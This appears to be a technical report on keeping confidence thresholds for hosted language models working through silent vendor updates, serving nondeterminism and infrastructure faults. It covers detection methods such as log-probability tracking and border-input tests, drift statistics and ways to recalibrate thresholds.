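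The advantage of token probabilities over stated confidence depends on the prompt they are read after. In Kim and Kang's experiment, the stated ratings had an average AUROC of 0.702, which beat token probabilities read after a plain question but not those read after the full prompt. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, changing the prompt clearly changed which signal was better. This doesn't show that the ratings rank answers more steadily, because the experiment used the same ratings throughout. When Kim and Kang supplied answers for the models to rate, stated confidence barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones. An operator who always asks for short answers therefore still has good reason to prefer token probabilities.

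The vendor's interface can distort the comparison too. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) tested models that sort images of bowel tissue into nine classes. For MedGemma, the interface returned only the 20 most likely tokens, and for some images that list left out one of the classes. Token probabilities appeared better than ratings for choosing which cases to pass on, but the advantage came from those images. When all nine classes appeared, the ratings did better, and the token-based score did worse than a random choice. In another model, the ratings had a slightly higher AUROC on both sets of images (0.701 against 0.667, and 0.709 against 0.690).

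A model's stated confidence and the probability of its answer can move in opposite directions. In one conversational test of Qwen2.5-7B, *Not One Belief* found that in 172 of 200 cases the probability of the answer rose while the stated confidence stayed the same or fell. The pattern differed between models, and Phi-4's ratings moved the other way. An operator who switches from one signal to the other therefore can't convert the old threshold with a simple formula.

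For reasoning models, the choice between the two signals is less clear. Kumaran had both signals for seven combinations of model and dataset, and stated confidence ranked answers better in four, probably because it can reflect the whole written argument and not just the final answer token. But stated confidence still followed the model's later decision to commit more closely than it followed correctness. An operator with access to both signals needs to compare them on labelled examples from the actual task, and to repeat the comparison after an upgrade.

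## How often do models behind an API change, and can a customer tell?

Most customers reach a vendor's model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their programs send it requests. In the largest monitoring study, covering ten providers in 2025, a model behind an API had a large, unexplained change about once a year on average. The rate ranged from zero at OpenAI to about two a year at Fireworks, which hosts open models. Monitoring for such changes costs a customer between 14 cents and a few dollars per model per year, but the tests don't show whether a particular threshold still works.

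### Four kinds of change

A hosted model's confidence scores can shift for several reasons, and the customer may know about only some of them.

- The customer moves to a new version by putting a different model name in the code. This is the easiest change to prepare for.
- The vendor redirects an old name to another model. Cloudflare announced in *Planned model deprecations on Workers AI* (2026) that requests for Kimi K2.5 would go to Kimi K2.6, which costs more, from May 30, 2026. A program that still asked for K2.5 would then apply its old threshold to K2.6's scores.
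- The vendor changes the model's numerical precision. Together AI's changelog gives the precision of many models it hosts, such as 4 bits for GLM-5.3 and 8 bits for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. These model names don't include the precision, so a host could change it under the same name.
- The vendor changes the serving system, which includes the chips, the software that runs the model, the routing of requests to servers and any hidden instructions in the prompt.

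### Why scores vary when nothing has changed

Even an unchanged model can return slightly different log probabilities when it receives the same request twice. Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab explain why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Computers store only a limited number of digits for each value, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1, but (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because 0.1 is too small to change the stored digits of 10²⁰.

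A server saves time by processing several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how many other customers are sending requests at that moment. The batch size affects how the software splits each sum among the chip's processing cores, and so the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab points out that the calculations in a language model normally don't depend on the random order in which cores finish, although people often blame that for differences in results. If a server receives exactly the same batch twice, it gives exactly the same results.

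To measure the effect, He and his colleagues sent Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token. They got 80 different answers, all beginning with the same 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". When they used software that always adds numbers in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

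That software took 42 seconds instead of 26 to handle 1,000 requests in a test with a smaller model, even after some optimization. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in SGLang, a program for serving models. Only whoever runs the server can turn it on, and it doesn't make results identical across different hardware or software versions. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and type of chips also affect a model's answers, especially in reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can lead to a different line of reasoning.

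Like the rounding errors from quantization, this noise matters mainly for scores close to the threshold. If it moves the log-odds of a yes/no answer by up to 0.1, answers that usually score between about 0.78 and 0.82 could pass a threshold of 0.8 on one call and fail on the next. Scores averaged over a long answer can vary more, because the model may generate different text on each call.

### Tracking log probabilities

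API changes were a concern before language models became widespread. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) report in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that Chen, Zaharia and Zou found significant shifts in a third of the machine-learning APIs they tested for a 2022 paper. In 2023, the same researchers compared versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks. Those versions were publicly identified as different, so the comparison doesn't show that a model changed behind a fixed name.

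Running benchmarks continuously is expensive. A project called DailyBench tested five models four times a day, but it stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Chauvin and colleagues introduced a much cheaper test, which needs only one token of output per request:

1. The customer sends the prompt "x" and asks for one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Depending on the provider, the reply lists 5 to 20 of them.
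2. The customer repeats this N times, for example ten, and collects another N replies later.
3. If a token appears in some replies but not in others, the customer fills each gap with the lowest log probability in that reply, because the true value can't be higher.
4. For each token, the customer averages the log probabilities in each group of replies and takes the difference between the two averages. The test statistic S is the average size of these differences.

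In symbols, with n tokens and group averages aᵢ and bᵢ for token i:

S = (1/n) Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Suppose three tokens had average log probabilities of −0.5, −1.6 and −3.0 in the first group and −0.7, −1.3 and −3.1 in the second. The absolute differences are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, so S is 0.2.

A permutation test then checks whether serving noise could explain a value that large. The customer pools all 2N replies, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of N and recomputes S. If the model hasn't changed, the original split is no different from a random one. If only 1% of the random splits give an S of 0.2 or more, the p-value is 0.01, which is good evidence of a change.

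Such a short prompt can work because fine-tuning and quantization usually alter nearly all of a model's weights, which affects its reply to almost any prompt. Prompts of up to 33 tokens improved detection by only about one percentage point.

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered copies of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They made the copies by fine-tuning the models, removing some of their weights or adding random noise. Here AUROC is the chance that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one.

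| Method | AUROC | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities after "x" | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from MMLU | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of longer text outputs | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices. The lead over the algebra questions is within the margin of error, but the costs differ by a factor of more than 2,000. The log-probability test could often detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which changed the weights far less over the same number of steps.

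#### What four months of monitoring found

Chauvin and colleagues then sent the prompt every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints, each of which is one model served by one provider. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Each provider's tracking time in the table is the total across all of that provider's endpoints.

| Provider | Changes per endpoint per year | Suspected changes | Tracking time (years) | Endpoints |
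|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 | 4.1 | 14 |
| Lambda | 1.9 | 6 | 3.2 | 18 |
| Azure | 1.3 | 2 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Crusoe | 1.0 | 1 | 1.1 | 4 |
| Nebius | 0.9 | 7 | 8.2 | 36 |
| Chutes | 0.8 | 11 | 13.0 | 71 |
| xAI | 0.4 | 1 | 2.8 | 14 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 6.9 | 19 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Total | 0.86 | 37 | 42.8 | 189 |

The changes are only suspected because no provider confirmed one. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Two of the 37 suspected changes also appeared on a second endpoint for the same model, with one endpoint free and the other paid, so the number of separate events is probably 35.

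Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open models, whose users might expect stability because anyone can download the weights. The study tracked more open models, which explains only part of the gap. OpenAI, Azure and xAI together had three changes in a combined 11.3 years of tracking, or 0.27 per endpoint per year. The other seven providers had 34 changes in 31.5 years, or 1.08 per endpoint per year.

OpenAI's endpoints had no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years, compared with about six expected at the overall rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. This is good evidence that they were more stable than average, but if changes occur independently, a true rate of up to about 0.4 could still produce none in that time. The result also applies only to OpenAI's own service. Azure's GPT-4o endpoint changed during the study, while OpenAI's endpoint for a dated version of GPT-4o did not.

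The monitoring could also have missed many smaller changes. It compared each day's 24 replies with the previous day's, without a permutation test, and flagged a change only if S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. It would not have flagged the change in the worked example, where S was 0.2. An S of 1 means the log probabilities moved by an average of 1, which multiplies or divides a probability by about 2.7.

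The method works only where the API returns log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to models from more than 60 providers, 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded (23%) returned them. Access can also become more restrictive. In September 2025, requests for GPT-4.1 through OpenRouter began to fail unless they asked for at least 16 output tokens, although OpenAI's own API still accepted requests for fewer.

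### When the API returns only text

A customer who sees only text can detect small changes with prompts where the model's top two tokens are almost tied. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues call these prompts border inputs and their method B3IT (*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026). At temperature 0, a model picks the token with the highest logit. If two logits are almost tied, serving noise can change which is higher, so the same prompt sometimes gives one token and sometimes the other.

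Suppose tokens A and B each appear half of the time. An update then raises A's logit by 0.05, which is more than the noise. The model now gives A every time, even though the underlying probability of A relative to B has risen only from 0.50 to 0.51.

The customer finds border inputs by sending many one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those that produce more than one answer. Rounding makes exact ties between logits fairly common, though they would be almost impossible with unlimited precision. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues tried up to 2,000 prompts per endpoint and found at least one border input on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. For some of these, they had to pay for extra reasoning tokens.

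The customer then sends five border inputs 50 times each to establish how often each answer normally appears. Each later check needs only three replies per input. The test statistic is the total variation distance between the old and new shares of each answer, averaged over the five inputs. If an input that used to split evenly between two answers now always gets the same one, its distance is 0.5. Three replies can't divide equally between two answers, so an input with an even split has an expected distance of 0.25 even if nothing has changed.

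In tests on altered copies of nine open models, B3IT detected changes with an AUROC of 0.9, using hourly checks that would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The best earlier text-only method reached 0.61 at a similar cost and 0.88 at $67 a year.

In a live test, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days in early 2026. They counted a change if the distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days. Eight endpoints met that condition. Together AI's changelog confirmed that one of the changes was caused by a redirect on January 29 from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Two others involved DeepSeek-V3-0324 on Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected that model to DeepSeek-V3.1 on January 23, and the paper suggests, based on the timing, that the other two hosts may have made a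 similar swap.

Eight changes in 23 days is about 2.4 per endpoint per year. That is nearly three times the rate in the earlier study, but the two aren't directly comparable because B3IT detects smaller shifts and this test used mostly cheap endpoints over a short period. The providers haven't confirmed the other seven alarms, so some of those could also be false.

B3IT requires access to the first token the model produces. It failed with two open reasoning models on Amazon Bedrock because the API did not return the reasoning that came before the answer. Border inputs found for one model are of little use for another, so the customer has to search again after every confirmed change.

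### What an alarm means for a threshold

Neither monitoring study tested a confidence threshold. An alarm in either study is evidence that a model or its serving system changed, but a threshold can still work after an alarm and can fail without one.

B3IT can flag changes too small to matter. In the example with tokens A and B, a shift of 0.05 in one logit changed every answer to a border input. On an ordinary yes/no question, the same shift would move a score from 0.80 to 0.81. Log probability tracking gives every listed token equal weight, so a fall in probability from 0.00001 to 0.000001 counts as much as a fall from 0.5 to 0.05, although few applications use tokens that unlikely.

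One change that triggered an alarm on Chutes might not have affected a threshold at all. The tokens' names changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software turned tokens into text. A threshold on the top token's probability would have kept working unless the code looked for a token with a particular spelling.

A tuned threshold can also break without an alarm. A shift of −0.4 in log-odds lowers a yes/no score from 0.80 to 0.73, enough to escalate an answer that used to pass. If the log probabilities after "x" moved by a similar amount, S would be well below the cut-off of 1. Fine-tuning can also affect a customer's own task much more than it affects the reply to a single letter. An alarm is therefore a reason to check the system's own scores, but they still need checking when there is no alarm.

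### Faults in the serving system

Sometimes the outputs change although nobody has touched the weights. In August and September 2025, three faults lowered the quality of Claude's answers, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025):

- A routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers. At its worst, in one hour on August 31, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.
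- A wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips corrupted some output. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from August 25 to 28, and Sonnet 4 until September 2.
- A bug in the software that compiles code for TPUs disrupted the selection of the most likely tokens. It affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Anthropic runs Claude on three types of chip and requires them to give equivalent results, so customers normally need not care which one handles a request. Its incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), dates a routing error from August 5 to September 4. Anthropic also says it has never deliberately lowered quality to cope with demand. Users' reports helped it find the bugs.

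Pinning a version would not have protected a threshold from these faults, because the name still pointed to the right model. The faults were also hard for customers to detect. Anthropic's API returns no log probabilities, which rules out the cheapest test. If the routing error struck requests at random, three test requests to Sonnet 4 had a 59% chance of all missing it, even during the worst hour. Unlike an update, an intermittent fault leaves most requests with their usual scores and gives a minority abnormal ones, so no single new threshold suits both groups.

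Changes to a product built on top of the API can have similar effects. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced complaints from spring 2026 to three changes in its coding assistant, Claude Code, and in related products. It lowered the default reasoning effort, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and told the model to keep its final responses to 100 words or fewer unless the task required more detail. Weeks of testing before the release found no problem with that last instruction, but one later evaluation showed that it caused a 3% drop.

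The API was unaffected, so a customer who monitored only the API would have found nothing wrong. But the changes reached the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, so a system built with it could have received a new prompt that its operator didn't write. Chauvin and colleagues mention three related incidents in 2025, in which xAI's Grok chatbot ran with altered system prompts on the social network X. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

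### What vendors promise

Many vendors offer pinned versions, often with a date in the name, and announce when they will retire them. How much protection this gives depends on how the vendor handles requests after that date. Baseten planned to return an error for requests to the two old names once its *Model API Deprecation (DeepSeek R1 0528, Qwen3 235B A22B Instruct 2507)* took effect. Nebius' *Model Deprecations* (2026) likewise set August 31, 2026 as the last day customers could send requests to the affected models. An error interrupts the service, but the operator then has to choose a new model and has an obvious reason to tune a new threshold. If the vendor redirects requests to another model, as at Cloudflare, the program keeps running with a threshold tuned for the old one.

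Together AI's *Deprecations* page sets out when an old model name can be redirected to a new release. If the release counts as an upgrade of the same model line, the old name points to it after three days' notice. If it counts as a new model, both models remain available for two weeks and the customer has to switch. A release can qualify as an upgrade if it meets one of several criteria, such as belonging to the same architecture family, and shows none of the signs of a new model, such as a large shift in behavior. Another criterion is "strongly compatible" behavior, meaning that similar prompts work and evaluation results are similar. But models with similar evaluation results can have different confidence scores, as the fine-tuning experiments by Shihab and colleagues showed. The rules don't mention numerical precision.

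The move from Mistral 7B to Ministral 14B shows how broadly a vendor can interpret such rules. Together AI lists the change as an upgrade within the same lineage, while Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues call Ministral 14B an entirely different model. It has about twice as many parameters as Mistral 7B. On February 25, 27 days after the redirect began, Together AI removed Ministral 14B from its shared service too. An operator who had noticed the redirect and tuned a new threshold would have had to tune another within a month.

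A date in a model's name doesn't guarantee that the version will stay the same either, since Together AI redirected DeepSeek-V3-0324. Together AI says customers can always run the original version on a dedicated endpoint, a server reserved for one customer. But for DeepSeek-R1, which it also redirected, this now requires a monthly reservation because the model is no longer available on demand.

Vendors of moderation services are more open about thresholds. OpenAI's moderation guide still warns that policies based on its scores may need recalibration. Its examples use omni-moderation-latest, so a customer who copies them doesn't request a fixed version. Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing* page gives almost the same warning, but its examples use a dated name, mistral-moderation-2603. Neither warning includes a schedule or an estimate of how far scores might move.

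Mistral also lets customers set their own thresholds in a request, such as 0.1 for sexual content, and block anything that exceeds them. If the customer doesn't name a moderation model in the request, Mistral uses the default, so if Mistral replaces the default, the customer's old thresholds will apply to the new model's scores. Mistral returns the scores with each response, so the customer can record them and look for a shift.

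## How can operators notice that their scores have shifted?

Operators can detect many shifts with almost no extra work by counting and comparing the scores their systems already log. Replaying saved requests takes some model calls and shows whether the model or the traffic has changed. To check whether high scores still go with right answers, operators need graded answers, and grading takes people's time.

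There is little evidence on how well these checks work in practice. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, 78 of which presented a monitoring approach or tool. Only nine of those evaluated it in live production, and 45 gave no formal evaluation. For generative AI, most of the evidence came from vendors and other non-academic sources.

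### Counts from the log

Operators can calculate the escalation rate from just a record of what happened to each request. If a system escalates 30% of 10,000 requests a week, chance alone rarely changes the rate by more than 1.3 percentage points from one week to the next. A fall from 30% to 10%, as in the invented cascade, would stand out. With only 200 requests a week, a change of 9 percentage points could still be due to chance.

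The system has to count missing scores separately, before any code replaces them with a default. Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* describes a similar rule for input data, under which engineers record missing values as missing instead of replacing them with a constant. Uber also tracks the score distributions, calibration and entropy of its live models. Its post covers a platform for all kinds of machine learning and doesn't report how often these checks caught a shifted confidence score.

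Operators can detect scores bunching at one value by tracking the share of requests that receive the most common score. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of several models grade research proposals. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific rationale for each. Zhang and Yang propose an alarm when more than half of the scores share one value. That limit would not suit every system, since Gemini 3.1 Pro normally gives 68% of its answers a confidence of 100. Operators can avoid this problem by comparing the share with its usual level.

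When a model must choose from fixed options, operators can also monitor the total probability it gives those options. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tracks this total because a low value means the model would probably write something else if the software allowed it.

### Comparing score distributions

Two common measures compare this week's scores with those from a reference period, such as the weeks just after the operator tuned the threshold. One is the KS distance introduced earlier, which here is maxₜ |F_week(t) − F_reference(t)|.

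The other, the population stability index (PSI), sorts the scores into bands and adds up the differences between the bands' shares. With pⱼ as band j's share this week and qⱼ as its share in the reference period:

PSI = Σⱼ (pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(pⱼ / qⱼ)

Suppose a cascade has a threshold of 0.8 and logs these scores:

| Score | Reference share | This week's share | Gap between cumulative shares | Contribution to PSI |
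|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 10% | 5% | 5 points | 0.035 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 20% | 15% | 10 points | 0.014 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 30% | 25% | 15 points | 0.009 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 40% | 55% | 0 points | 0.048 |

The KS distance is 0.15, or slightly more if the operator uses individual scores instead of bands. The PSI is 0.106. The escalation rate has fallen from 30% to 20%.

By the usual rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.10 means little change, and a PSI of 0.25 or more means action is needed. *Metric Hub* (2026) sets the upper threshold at 0.2 instead. Either way, a PSI of 0.106 is barely above the range for little change, even though a third of the escalations have disappeared.

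Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, points out that these limits have no statistical basis, because the PSI that chance produces depends on the number of scores and bands. With n scores in one period, m in the other and r bands, the quantity

nm / (n + m) × PSI

approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with r − 1 degrees of freedom if nothing has changed. For four bands, it exceeds 7.8 only 5% of the time. With 10,000 scores in each period, any PSI above 0.0016 is therefore unlikely to be chance. With 50 in each period, the limit is 0.31, so even a PSI of 0.25 could be.

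A test on a large sample can also flag changes too small to matter. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), which covers credit scoring, describes a test of whether a change exceeds a size the user has chosen. For a threshold, a practical choice is the largest acceptable change in the escalation rate. The actual change in that rate can't exceed the KS distance between the old and new score distributions.

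The PSI also depends on the choice of bands. If nearly all scores are above 0.999, as GPT-4.1-mini's were on three benchmarks, ten equal-width bands put almost every score in the top one. The PSI then stays near 0 even if many scores cross a threshold of 0.9995. The PSI also can't be calculated if a band is empty in one of the periods. For such cases, Ba recommends the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure that allows empty bands. For stated confidence, each rating can have its own band.

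Frequent testing creates false alarms. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, repeated every week on independent data, has a 93% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, simulated the common practice of repeating such a test after every new observation. Testing this often raised a false alarm in 75% of the unchanged streams on one dataset and 67% on another. *SHIFT-JEV* instead uses simulations to set its alarm levels so that at most 5% of unchanged streams ever raise an alarm.

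### Has the model changed, or the requests?

Live scores depend on both the model and the requests, so operators can't tell from the scores alone which of the two has changed. If a billing error prompts thousands of confusing emails, an email sorter's scores fall just as they might after an update. In *Operationalizing AI for Good*, Abilov, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a classifier they built for an organization called Insecurity Insight to find news about violence affecting aid work. At one threshold they considered, a newly added news source would have supplied 850 of the 951 English articles for people to review each week. The articles alone made the difference, since the same model scored every source.

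Operators can replay a fixed set of requests to tell whether scores shifted because the live requests changed or because the system did. They save, say, 500 requests with their full prompts, retrieved documents, answers and scores, then send them again on a schedule. Because the inputs are identical, any change beyond normal noise must come from the model, its settings or the serving system. If the live escalation rate rises from 30% to 42% while the number of escalations in the saved set goes from 150 to 153, the likely cause is a change in the live requests.

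| Live scores | Replayed scores | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Unchanged | The requests changed |
| Changed | Changed | The model or serving system changed, and perhaps the requests too |
| Unchanged | Changed | Two changes cancel out, or the saved set no longer resembles the traffic |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | No visible shift, though correctness may have changed |

The operator can measure normal noise by replaying the set twice before anything changes. Noise can be large when the model samples its output. Zhang and Yang had most of their models grade the same proposals twice at a temperature of 0.6, and the rank correlation between the two passes was only 0.68 to 0.82.

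A replay should follow the same path as live requests. In *From weeks to a day*, Saberidokht reports that Airbnb had checked each component of a language-model system separately, but the complete system still behaved unexpectedly. Airbnb now runs a small set of inputs through the whole production path before each release. The set reflects ordinary traffic but includes extra rare cases and inputs that caused past incidents.

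Airbnb also stores evaluation scores and reuses them when the input and settings are the same, which saves money and removes noise. But a replay meant to detect a silent vendor update has to call the model again, because the stored scores would still be the old ones.

In a system that retrieves documents, the search index can also change. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists retrieval, tools and safety policies among the possible sources of drift. Operators can tell whether the model or the index changed by replaying requests twice, once with the saved documents and once with a new search.

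An operator who controls the update can also run the old and new models on the same live requests and send users only the old model's output. Uber calls this shadow testing and uses it for more than 75% of its critical online applications. Using live requests avoids the problem of an outdated saved set, but the comparison isn't possible after a silent update, when the old model is no longer available.

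### Counting changed outcomes

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simple statistic for comparing two versions of a system. It is the share of requests whose outcome changes, where the outcome is the type of action the system takes, such as answering, abstaining or escalating:

D = share of requests x for which g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)

Here g(x) is the outcome for request x, and the operator estimates D on a fixed set of requests. Suppose the old version answers 350 of 500 saved requests and escalates the other 150. After an update, the system escalates 40 of the requests it used to answer and answers 40 it used to escalate. The escalation rate is still 30%, but 80 of the 500 outcomes have changed, so D is 16%.

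A high D isn't necessarily bad, since the new version may escalate the right requests more often. Someone should inspect the 80 requests that D identifies. Some requests near the threshold will change outcome even between two runs of the same version, so D needs a baseline too. Abbas and colleagues recommend testing each update on new requests as well as the fixed set. *RADE* is a conceptual paper and doesn't measure D on a real system.

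Abbas and colleagues also note that the statistic can't detect a changed answer when the outcome stays the same. If the updated model gives a different answer to 60 of the saved requests but still answers all of them, those 60 add nothing to D. They recommend scoring the answers for correctness as well. Counting the changed answers is easier and needs no labels, but it doesn't show which version was right.

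### What unlabelled checks miss

An update can reorder scores, as in the earlier table, and break their link to correctness without changing the escalation rate, the KS distance or the PSI. A replay shows that individual scores have moved, but not whether the new order is better or worse. If a shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, a replay detects no change, because the model still gives the old answer with the same confidence, even though that answer is now wrong.

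Confidence scores can also have a plausible-looking distribution but no link to correctness. In *SenseAI* (2026), a model judged financial sentiment in 1,439 cases and stated its confidence in each judgment. The ratings ranged from 55% to 84%, but people corrected answers rated 70% about as often as those rated 60%.

Some methods estimate accuracy without new labels by making assumptions about what has changed. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, introduced average thresholded confidence (ATC):

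1. On labelled examples, measure the model's accuracy, such as 80%.
2. Find the score that 80% of those examples exceed, such as 0.72.
3. On new, unlabelled requests, take the share of scores above 0.72 as the estimated accuracy.

Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC) estimates a model's accuracy as the share of new scores above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.72 and 70% of the new scores exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 70%. In tests on image and text classifiers, ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

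Garg and colleagues also prove that no such method works for every kind of change. An invented example shows why. A classifier labels an email a billing question if it mentions an invoice. Of 1,000 emails, 500 are billing questions. An invoice is mentioned in 450 of those and in 150 of the other 500. The classifier is right on the 450 billing questions that mention an invoice and the 350 other emails that don't, so it is right on 800 emails, or 80%.

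Later, 780 of 1,000 emails mention an invoice. If this is because 800 customers now have billing questions, the classifier is right on 720 of their emails and 140 of the other 200, or 86% overall. But if 75% of emails that mention an invoice are still billing questions, and 87.5% of the rest are still about something else, it is right on only 78%. The unlabelled emails look the same in both cases, so any accuracy estimate based on them alone must be wrong in at least one.

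ATC also depends on the classifier staying fixed, so it is unsuitable for detecting damage from a model update. In the earlier example of a model with 75% accuracy and scores spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, ATC would set its cut-off at 0.625. If an update doubles the logits, 87% of the scores exceed that cut-off, so ATC's accuracy estimate rises to 87% while actual accuracy stays at 75%.

### Grading a random sample

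Operators can check this most directly by having people grade a random sample of answers from both sides of the threshold. Sampling only escalated requests would miss the errors that reach users. In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026), models gave wrong answers to 36% of all questions with confidence too high for the method to flag.

If graders find 20 errors in 200 accepted answers, the estimated error rate is 10%. The 95% margin of error is

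1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 200) = 0.042

The true rate is therefore probably between about 6% and 14%. Halving this margin of error takes four times as many cases, or 800. In the invented cascade, rising scores increased the error rate among accepted answers from 7% to 16%. Comparing 200 graded answers from before the change with 200 from after it would detect a rise of that size about three times in four.

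Graders need to see the cheap model's original answer to each escalated request, not the stronger model's replacement, so the system has to save both. Suppose the cascade escalates 30% of requests, and the cheap model is wrong on 10% of the accepted requests and 50% of the escalated ones. Its overall error rate is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 50% = 22%. A later sample might show a 22% error rate in both groups. The cheap model's accuracy and the escalation rate would be unchanged, but the score would no longer separate right answers from wrong ones at the threshold.

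User feedback is usually slower. According to *data distribution shifts and monitoring* (2022), a service that recommends clothes may wait weeks for customers to receive the items and try them on.

In *Operationalizing AI for Good*, human reviewers graded the articles that a classifier marked as relevant, and their grades revealed a drop in precision across all three languages in the last month of data. Precision is the share of marked articles that are relevant, so it can't show whether the classifier has begun to reject relevant ones. For English articles about food security, F1 appeared to fall from 0.679 in tests to 0.014 in use, but Abilov and colleagues found that reviewers had left out labels because their instructions were unclear.

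Labels from another model can supplement a small sample of human labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) presents a method that combines the two. When prompts became harder in a simulated question-answering service, the method raised the alarm sooner on average and kept false alarms below its 15% limit.

### When a model does the grading

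Many operators use a language model to grade answers because it is cheaper than people, but a vendor can update that model too. In DZone's *If You Can Survive a Toddler, You Can Ship LLMs in Production*, an engineer reports that a provider's unannounced update invalidated months of scores. Scores can vary even without an update. Saberidokht says Airbnb's grader varies by about 1% between runs on the same data, so a 2% change in the average may come from the product, the grader or the reference answers.

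Zhang and Yang found that a new version of a grader can be either stricter or more lenient than the old one. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5, while GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4. The two GPT versions disagreed on 12.5% of pass-or-fail decisions in a test of 48 proposals, but on 33% in a larger set, so a small test can understate the change.

Li's method detects such changes with anchors, which are answers that people have already graded. The current grader regularly rescores the anchors. Because the anchors and their human grades stay fixed, a change in the average gap between the grader's scores and the human grades indicates that the grader has changed rather than the product.

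To limit false alarms from constant checking, Li keeps running totals that behave like a gambler's money in a fair game. Each total starts at 1 and grows when the gap moves in the direction that total tests for. If the grader hasn't changed, a given total has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however often someone checks it.

Li tested this by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through simulated streams of 1,200 answers. The new grader raised most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one re-graded for every five answers, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 anchors and one re-graded for every 20 answers, it detected the change in only four of 60 runs on each dataset. A silent update that shifts scores less than this model swap could be harder to detect.

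Anchors can't reveal every problem with a grader. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged grader can agree less with people on new kinds of cases. Its scores on the old anchors would stay the same, so people also need to grade some recent answers.

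## How is a threshold reset after a change?

The easiest fix is to move the threshold until the system escalates the same share of requests as before. This requires no labelled data and restores the earlier cost, but it may not restore the accuracy. To restore the error rate, operators have to score labelled examples with the new model, typically a few hundred for each task. If the new scores no longer separate right answers from wrong ones, no threshold will work, and operators need a different signal for deciding which requests to escalate.

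### Matching the old escalation rate

Suppose a cascade used to escalate 30% of requests. The operator replays a saved set of requests through the new model, sorts the new scores and sets the threshold at the score that 30% of them fall below. With F(t) as the share of saved requests that score below t, the new threshold is the value that satisfies

F_new(new threshold) = F_old(old threshold)

If the update only stretched the scale, this restores every earlier decision, as moving the threshold from 0.8 to 0.94 did in the doubling example.

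Thresholds set this way come close to their target rate on similar requests. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) tested thresholds that make a model abstain partway through its reasoning. When the thresholds were set on half of the test questions, the abstention rate on the other half differed from the target by less than 1.2 percentage points on average.

Shire and Kim used the same approach on their safety filter. In nine tests covering seven updates, they set a new threshold using prompts already known to be harmless. This brought the average false alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the 1% target. But a threshold set using only harmless prompts doesn't control how many harmful prompts the filter catches.

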